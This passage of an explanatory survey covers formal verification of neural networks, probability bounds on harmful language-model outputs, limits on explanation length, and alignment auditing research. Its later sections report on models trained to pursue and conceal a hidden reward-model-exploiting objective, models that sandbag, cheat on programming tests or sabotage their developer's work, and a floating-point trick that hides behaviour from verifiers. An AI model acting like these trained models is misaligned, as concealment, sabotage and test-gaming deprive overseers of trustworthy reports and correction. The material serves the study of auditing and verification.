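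Another option is to keep the network's own parts and look for the small circuit that carries out a task. To test a circuit, researchers usually freeze all the other parts at a constant value, such as zero, and check on sample inputs that the output barely changes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the samples with a verifier. The method feeds the same input to the full network and a copy of the circuit, and uses the verifier to prove that their scores never differ by more than a set tolerance for any input in a neighbourhood of given images. It then removes parts from the circuit one at a time for as long as the proof still succeeds.

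The table compares circuits that the same procedure found using either samples or the verifier. Each circuit's parts are neurons for digits and filters for the other images. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image.

| Images | Parts (sampling) | Faithful in the whole neighbourhood | Parts (verifier) | Time (verifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
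| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second in every case, but most of the circuits it found stopped matching the network on some inputs near the images they had passed on. Adding a few parts fixed this. The choice of constant for the frozen parts caused a similar problem. When the verifier let the frozen parts take any value they could reach for nearby inputs, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with a fixed constant stayed faithful.

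These circuits are much smaller than the patterns of almost 500 neurons for a digit. But the guarantee covers only neighbourhoods of particular images, and practically no new images fall within them. The experiments also used small vision networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also aims to extend findings about single inputs to bounded neighbourhoods.

A network can also have more than one provably faithful explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. Its six parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂.

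The first part alone is a faithful circuit, because it computes x₂. The second and fourth parts together are another, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) is also x₂, and neither is enough alone. An auditor could receive two proved explanations, one in which the network ignores x₁ and one in which it uses x₁ and then cancels it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go beyond matching outputs and call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activity at each layer. This standard is better for an auditor who wants to know how a model reaches its answers, but it is harder to meet.

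### A postcondition for text

The CLIP rules had a second problem. Their postcondition was "the answer is right", and no formula defines which pictures show a car. Gopinath and colleagues had the same problem with a network that predicts the noise of an aircraft wing section. They wanted to prove that its predictions are within 0.192 of the true value, but nobody knows the true value for every input. So they changed the postcondition to require that the prediction stay within the range of outputs on the recorded inputs that follow the rule, widened by 0.192 at each end. A verifier can check this, but a prediction can be badly wrong and still fall within the range.

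Open-ended text makes this harder. A request can have many good answers, and a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on another. A useful postcondition needs a test that any text either passes or fails, and a statement of how often the model's answers pass.

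Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) call such a test an oracle in *BEAVER*. An oracle can be any program that reads a complete answer and always gives the same verdict on the same text, such as a search for certain strings, a tool that scans code for security flaws, a trained classifier, or a language model that acts as a judge. They acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, and that no program can decide for all code whether it is secure. Their guarantees therefore cover only the oracle's verdicts. If the oracle looks for phone numbers by searching for digits, an answer that spells the number out in words will pass. If the oracle is a classifier, the proof relies on a second network whose judgements have not been proved correct.

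### How to bound the probability of a bad answer

The tool BEAVER calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the answer to a given prompt passes the oracle. It does this by exploring possible answers from most to least likely. In a made-up example, the prompt asks for an employee's phone number, and an answer passes if it contains no phone number.

| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
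|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| Run the model once: the answer starts with "Sorry" (70%), the number (20%) or "Call" (10%) | 0 | 1 |
| Run it after "Sorry": the answer ends there 90% of the time, so "Sorry" alone has a probability of 63% | 0 | 1 |
| Test "Sorry": it passes | 0.63 | 1 |
| Run it after the number: the answer ends there 80% of the time, so the number alone has a probability of 16% | 0.63 | 1 |
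| Test the number: it fails | 0.63 | 0.84 |

The lower bound is the total probability of the answers that have passed. The upper bound adds the probability of everything the tool has not yet resolved, here 21%. Both bounds hold at every step, so an auditor can stop at any time. If the auditor requires at least a 90% probability of a passing answer, three runs of the model are enough to prove this prompt risky, because that probability is at most 84%. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration needs fewer runs to resolve all answers above a chosen probability.

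They tested the tool on five open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion weights, for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, it proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method based on random sampling did. No other method described so far has proved anything about models nearly this large. The compact proofs covered every input, but only for networks with a few thousand weights.

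BEAVER reaches this scale by covering only one prompt at a time. It does not mine anything, because it does not use the network's internals and a person supplies both the prompt and the oracle. It proves how a model behaves on that prompt without explaining why.

Long answers are also a problem. If no token has a probability above 90%, no answer of 100 tokens can have a probability above 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The tool would have to examine at least that many answers to account for all the probability. Proving a prompt safe requires accounting for nearly all of it, so it is often harder than proving a prompt risky, which takes only a few likely bad answers.

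Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, reduce the search by considering only the most likely tokens at each step. Their tool can then check statements about how a text develops, and they used it on Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, among others. But the results hold only for this restricted way of generating text. In the phone number example, a limit of two tokens per step would remove "Call", so the tool would not detect the problem if every answer starting with "Call" revealed the number.

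### From one prompt to many

An auditor usually wants a guarantee that covers many prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why a guarantee for all prompts up to a certain length is too ambitious for a verifier that can only run the model and look at its output. In the worst case, the verifier has to try every prompt, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a structured set of prompts, such as all those that fit a fixed pattern.

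This argument does not apply to a verifier that uses the weights. The cubic proof for the small transformer covered all of the about 10^36 possible sequences of 20 numbers. Nobody understands the weights of large models well enough to skip cases in this way.

Researchers are also trying to improve the verifiers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) runs verifiers across many processors with the techniques developers use for large models. More hardware helps verifiers handle larger models, but it would not tighten bounds that grow looser with every layer. Developers can also train a network so that it cannot amplify small differences beyond a fixed factor. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, this reduces accuracy, and the resulting guarantees are too weak to justify the loss.

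Combining proofs with sampling covers many prompts with less computation. Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random from a defined collection, prove whether each one is risky, and calculate a confidence interval for the whole collection. In their collections, adversarial instructions surrounded an ordinary request. For every model and task, they could state with 95% confidence that at least 42% of these instructions make the model risky. This method suits audits because an outsider could recompute the figure for the prompts they expect in practice. But the figure would be of little use if users wrote different prompts.

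### Rare behaviour

Sampling alone is a poor way to rule out rare behaviour. If 3,000 random answers contain no bad one, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are bad. Lowering that limit to 1 in a million would take three million random answers, none of them bad.

BEAVER can find a bad answer with a probability of 1 in a million without waiting for the model to produce it by chance. The number of model runs this takes depends on how the model spreads its probability. At any given length, fewer than a million partial answers can each have a probability above 1 in a million, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. In the worst case, BEAVER might therefore need almost a million runs for every position in the answer, which is no less computation than sampling. It needs fewer runs when the model strongly prefers a few continuations. Even then, many answers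 with probabilities below 1 in a million could together make up a large share of the total probability.

Wadhwa and colleagues also apply the method to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since people often judge these models' safety by that reasoning. The tool fixes a piece of reasoning and bounds the probability that an acceptable answer follows it. In the two models they tested, how well the answers followed the reasoning varied greatly between tasks.

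For explanations, giving up certainty can also make the computation much easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) compares explanations of one decision with explanations of a model's decisions on average. Consider a model that answers 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, with all four combinations equally likely. It answers 1 for the input (1, 0), and if we fix nothing, a random input gets the same answer 75% of the time. If we fix x₂ = 0, this falls to 50%. So adding a feature can make an explanation of one decision worse, which makes minimal explanations hard to find.

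Averaged over all inputs, adding a feature never makes the explanation worse. In the example, two random inputs get the same answer 62.5% of the time, or 75% of the time if they have the same x₂. Bassan and colleagues prove that a program can therefore find a minimal average explanation efficiently, even for a neural network that it can run but not inspect, as long as the average is taken over a fixed dataset. This suits data with named columns, such as income and age, much better than text, because the third word of one prompt is unrelated to the third word of another.

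### Must a complete explanation be too long to read?

So far, the obstacles have been practical. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that there is also one in principle. They prove that four things cannot all be true at once: the task is complex, the AI performs it well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. By completely faithful they mean that a fixed program can calculate from it the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. Leaving out small terms, their result is

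−log Q(y | x) + L ≥ C(y | x)

where x is a prompt, y is the right answer, and Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. L is the length of the explanation in bits, and C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x.

The proof builds such a program. The explanation contains all the model's probabilities, so a short code is enough to pick y from the possible answers. A standard code needs about −log Q bits, which is 10 bits if the model gives y a probability of 1 in 1,024. The explanation and the code together produce y, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest program that does. If that program has 1,000 bits, the explanation needs about 970 bits, minus a constant.

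Explanations become long when a model gives arbitrary information with confidence, not simply when its answers are complex. A typical sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has no description much shorter than 1,000 bits, but a perfect model of the coin gives it a probability of 1 in 2^1,000. Picking out the sequence under those probabilities takes 1,000 bits, which accounts for all its complexity, so "each toss is 50/50" is a complete explanation. If a task's only right answer is a fixed random string, a model that gives that answer with certainty must contain the string, and so must its explanation. Suzuki and Wang use an example of this kind to show that their result can be nontrivial.

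For text, though, the result is weaker than it sounds. The shortest program for an answer is never much longer than the answer, because a program can contain the text and print it. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, which is about a page if the answer is 300 words. Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the shortest explanation for any single prompt, but this doesn't raise the minimum beyond the length of the longest answer.

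Treating a million prompts as one long prompt gives a stronger version. If a model has memorized a million unrelated ten-digit phone numbers, a complete explanation must include about ten million digits, as much text as 20 novels. Large language models have certainly learned a great many unrelated facts, so a complete explanation of one would plausibly be very long too. Suzuki and Wang support this conclusion by noting that nobody produced good text with small programs before large models arrived. They call the conclusion a hypothesis and accept that no calculation can confirm it.

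Their second premise is that nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read. At 238 words a minute, a person reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year. Reading a model with 7 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, would take seven years. But people rarely understand something by reading all of it. Someone who knows that a model looks up phone numbers in a list understands that part of the model without reading the list.

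Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that understanding is closely linked to compression, but note that a zip file does not help anyone understand the original file. They focus on how a model generalises to new inputs, and conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn for this. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They don't prove it, and they admit that models may also rely on memorised answers or collections of unreliable shortcuts. Both positions could be right, because a model's general methods might be short to describe even if its memorised facts would take many volumes to write out.

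Complete faithfulness is the premise that matters most for mined properties. A mined property leaves out most of the model's behaviour, but it is exactly true of the inputs it covers. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for an application, which mined properties could do. They also conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are never completely faithful. This is reasonable if it isn't taken to mean that every explanation is partly false.

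### Could AI systems do the reading and proving?

AI agents now write very long computer-checked proofs in mathematics. A small program checks every step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust its author. Proofs about neural networks could work the same way. Agents could try thousands of explanations on a larger network and turn each into a compact proof. They could guess freely, because a wrong explanation cannot make the bound false. This would remove much of the labour, but it might not solve the problem of structureless errors.

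Delegating the reading to an AI is riskier. A language model could summarise a pattern of 491 neurons in one sentence, but the proof would cover only the pattern. An incomplete summary could mislead an auditor, as incomplete comments misled the programmers who judged postconditions. It would be safer for the AI to turn its summary into a formal rule and have a verifier check that rule too.

Someone still has to judge whether the proved statement is the right one. In mathematics this is often easy. Mathematicians agreed on the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem centuries before anyone proved it. Nobody has agreed on such statements for language models. Suppose an agent proves that, for every prompt of a certain form, the probability of an answer containing a phone number is below 1 in 10,000. An auditor would still have to judge whether people will phrase their requests that way,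 whether the oracle recognises a number written in words, and whether 100 leaks per million answers are acceptable, because a proof checker cannot answer these questions.

AI systems can help with this judgement but cannot yet replace it, since language models also tend to accept bad specifications. An agent that chooses both the statement and the proof can succeed by choosing a statement that is easy to prove, such as one about a form of prompt that nobody uses. The auditor could guard against this by writing the statement, or by asking for examples to judge, as the tool PICK does. These could include a prompt that the statement covers, a similar prompt that it doesn't, and an answer that only just passes the oracle. Language models have an advantage over digit classifiers here, because their inputs and outputs are text that an auditor can read.

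## An audit of a language model with a hidden objective

An auditor has to know what to worry about before writing a statement for a verifier to prove. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether auditors could work this out for themselves. They trained a language model to pursue an aim and conceal it, then asked four teams who didn't know the aim to investigate. Three found it. This kind of exercise is a good test of whether a method helps an audit, because the organisers know the right answer.

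### Training the objective in

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models make systematic errors, and a language model can learn to exploit those errors. The hidden objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, whether or not users want it.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion weights. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 errors of reward models, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places and film recommendations at the end of an answer. Next they trained it on pairs of answers to prefer the one that exploited more of these errors, whereas the original study used reinforcement learning at this stage.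 Finally, they collected conversations in which the model had admitted its objective and trained it to prefer answers that concealed the objective.

The researchers left five of the errors out of the second stage, but the model came to exploit those more often too, so it had apparently learned a general aim instead of a list of habits. The last stage then succeeded in training the model to conceal that aim. Before this stage, when asked about its film recommendations, the model said that reward models favour them. Afterwards it said they were a way to encourage further learning, and it almost never admitted its aim, even to a questioner who already knew about it.

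### What the successful teams found

In the original study, the three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tested the model's behaviour and inspected its internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which, like crosscoders, learn features that people can try to label. Their evidence consisted of clues to the objective rather than proofs, and one revealing document or answer can be enough to start an investigation.

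Some of these clues are fragile. Marks and colleagues also had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the errors. When they asked it to continue a text about "the assistant", 11.4% did. In the replication, both rates fell to almost zero after the concealment training.

Inspecting features worked better. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found one feature that switched on when the model recommended films, added needless decimals or urged people to vote, and also when it processed the documents describing these errors. A mined property such as "if this feature is on, the model is exploiting an error" would probably be false, because in the original Llama model the same feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry. The researchers also knew the objective when they looked, and they are unsure whether the feature would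 have helped a team that didn't know it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes the same problem in a game about models that deliberately underperform. The auditing team failed to identify these models reliably, and several methods looked promising only after the game, when the researchers knew which models were underperforming on purpose. The paper therefore doesn't treat these later successes as strong evidence that the team would have won the game with these methods. The game also involved only one auditing team and ten models, too few to estimate how often auditors succeed.

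### Automated auditors

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure its success rate. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model from the 2025 game, search the model's training data and inspect its features. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on an early idea. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Searching the data and inspecting features were key to finding the objective. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be lower on other models.

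Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a broader test of 56 models. Each has one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, or cheating on programming tests, and has had training not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigates and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any of them matches the behaviour. These are some of the results:

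| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

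The best tools in this table don't look inside the network. Tools that look inside it, as property mining does, helped only with some models. When the researchers implanted the behaviour through documents and used the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by about four percentage points.

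A tool can also produce the right clue without helping the agent. For the model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. This resembles the experiments in which people followed a formal rule correctly and still misjudged it. An agent or person given a mined rule would have to form a suspicion from it and test it.

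Newer tools train the model to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on on hundreds of models with known behaviours to make a new model state its own behaviours. Agents with this tool succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench. The paper reports 53% for the next-best tool, but the table above lists 58% for text completion, so the lead may be only one percentage point. With the add-on, the replicated model with the hidden objective revealed 16 of the 52 errors, compared with two without it, but it never stated the objective itself.

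Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the add-on missed some of their seven implanted behaviours entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own method detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of falsely reported behaviours, but it needs the data used to train the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that slightly retrains the model on a small fixed dataset so that hidden behaviours appear without their usual trigger. Nobody has yet compared this method properly with other auditing methods.

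Researchers implanted behaviours in all these models through narrow training, which may make the models easier to audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it's unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

### Clearing an innocent model

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to a routine audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and one experienced researcher had two hours to decide which of the five were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly and gave each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one.

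The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had detected incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual conversations, but those conversations were hard to find among thousands of others. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring ones himself.

He was much less certain about the benign models. He put the chance that they were saboteurs below 50%, which is far from clearing them. Reading more harmless transcripts could not have cleared them completely, but a sound rule could at least have ruled out sabotage for the inputs it covers.

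A proof about the chocolate habit would be most useful for checking that further training had removed it. It could show that, for every request of the form "give me a recipe for" followed by a savoury dish, the probability that the answer mentions chocolate is below 1%. It would help less in finding the habit, because an auditor would have to suspect chocolate before knowing what to prove, and by then a few dozen recipes would probably reveal the habit.

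Even proofs about all 46 errors in the second training stage would not rule out the objective, since the model also exploited errors outside that list. The auditor would need a postcondition such as "the answer isn't written to get a high score from a reward model", and nobody knows how to write that as a formula. Mining doesn't remove this difficulty, because a person must first label the outcomes.

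A rule's region matters as much as its postcondition. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. A rule guaranteeing balanced feedback for every prompt that doesn't mention Anthropic could be true, and an auditor who relied on it would miss the problem. Similarly, two of the saboteurs sabotaged less than 1% of the ordinary user tasks in one test. A developer with something to hide could choose a region that leaves out the bad behavior.

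### Why outsiders can't check local explanations by sampling

The auditors discussed so far could question the model freely, but customers and outside groups often see only a model's decisions and the explanations that come with them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how many decisions and explanations someone would need to see to detect false explanations.

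An explanation here consists of a region around one input and a simple rule that is supposed to predict the model's answers in that region. If the region is a box and the rule always gives the same answer, the explanation has the same form as the box rules for the aircraft network, but without a proof. The local loss of an explanation is the share of realistic inputs in its region for which the rule is wrong. The auditor chooses a tolerance, say 10%, and wants to estimate how many explanations have a larger loss, using a random sample of real inputs with the model's decisions and explanations.

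A company might reject a job applicant and explain that it rejects everyone with a similar profile. Outsiders can catch a lie only if they see another applicant with such a profile whom the company accepted. If one applicant in a million fits the profile, they need to check a million applicants on average to find one who does.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that pooling the evidence from many explanations doesn't avoid this problem. Let λ be the share of realistic inputs that fall in the smallest region. Any auditing method with fewer than roughly 1/λ inputs will, for some model and set of box explanations, give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. They also give a method that succeeds with an amount of data proportional to 1/λ, so whether an audit is feasible depends on the size of the regions.

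The regions can be extremely small when there are many inputs. In one of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres and the model gives the middle one a different answer from the other two. Any straight-line explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or has a region containing at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. That limit is 1 in 81 with five inputs, about 1 in 1.2 billion with 20, and less than 1 in 10^373 with the 784 pixels of a digit image. The example is artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect real explanations of images to apply to similarly small regions. Neighbourhood rules for digits support this, since they cover practically no new images.

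The result applies to auditors who can't choose the inputs. An auditor who can submit made-up inputs could fill a box with them and look for contradictions. But those inputs might not resemble real applicants, and the auditor could still miss a rare exception. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can match the model's decisions and still mislead people in other ways.

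### Checking a developer's proof

A proof would make all this data unnecessary, because a sound rule has a local loss of zero however small its region is. But the claim "we have proved this rule" is no more useful than the explanation it replaces unless the auditor can check the proof.

Proofs are difficult to find but can be simple to check. If a verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running it through the network. If the verifier finds none, it can output a tree as a certificate. Each branch of the tree assumes that some neuron is on or off, and each end point contains numbers that show why the remaining inequalities contradict each other.

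The wedge rule from the small example network makes this concrete. With a on and b off, c receives 0.5a and d receives −0.5a. The network fails to answer class 1 only if c is no larger than d, so a counterexample would have to fall into one of these cases:

| Case | What a counterexample needs | Contradiction with a > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| d on | −0.5a > 0 | Doubling it gives −a > 0 |
| d off, c off | 0.5a ≤ 0 | Doubling it gives a ≤ 0 |
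| d off, c on | 0.5a ≤ 0, because c = 0.5a and d = 0 | Doubling it gives a ≤ 0 |

The certificate needs to contain only the three cases and the instruction to double each inequality. A checker confirms that no case is missing and does the arithmetic. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* explains that verifiers are too complex to prove correct, so it is better to trust only a small checker.

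Only a handful of verifiers produce proofs so far, according to *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), which presents one whose proofs an independent program can check. The proofs can also be enormous. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the size of a proof from the verifier Marabou depends heavily on how many times it splits a case, and that number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

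A valid certificate still applies only to a particular set of weights, and the developer might use others. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two cryptographic tools. The developer first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the weights without revealing them. Each decision then comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the prediction and its explanation came from the committed weights and reveals nothing else about them. On small networks, making a proof took at most a minute and a half and checking it took 0.12 seconds. But the proof shows only that the developer ran the explanation method LIME correctly, not that LIME's explanation is any good. Students in the text-detector experiment predicted worse after seeing LIME's explanations.

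Other researchers apply cryptography to verification itself. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs that a private network gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. The proofs work for networks with up to 2.9 million weights, and take five minutes to make and ten seconds to check. The replicated model with the hidden objective is about 24,000 times larger. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model owner and a data owner can calculate such a guarantee together without showing each other their data. Its security argument assumes both sides follow the procedure, so the method doesn't protect an auditor against a developer who enters the weights of a harmless model instead.

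Even the right weights aren't enough if the developer is dishonest. Rounding normally matters only near the edge of a rule's region, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a developer can exploit it deliberately. In exact arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1, but a computer using the common 32-bit format gets 0 because that format can't store the extra 1. A developer can build this sum into a network so that it behaves harmlessly in exact arithmetic and differently on such a computer. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would then correctly prove the harmless behaviour, which the real system never shows.

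Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden switches of this kind, and every verifier they tested failed on them. The switch doesn't depend on a special input, so a rule can cover every possible input and still miss it. An auditor would have to verify the network together with the number format, the order of operations and the hardware, which Szász and colleagues argue takes much more computation. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit, as one way to make such guarantees possible. A safeguard that takes less computation is to test the deployed system on inputs the rule covers, since a single broken prediction would show that the proof doesn't apply to that system.
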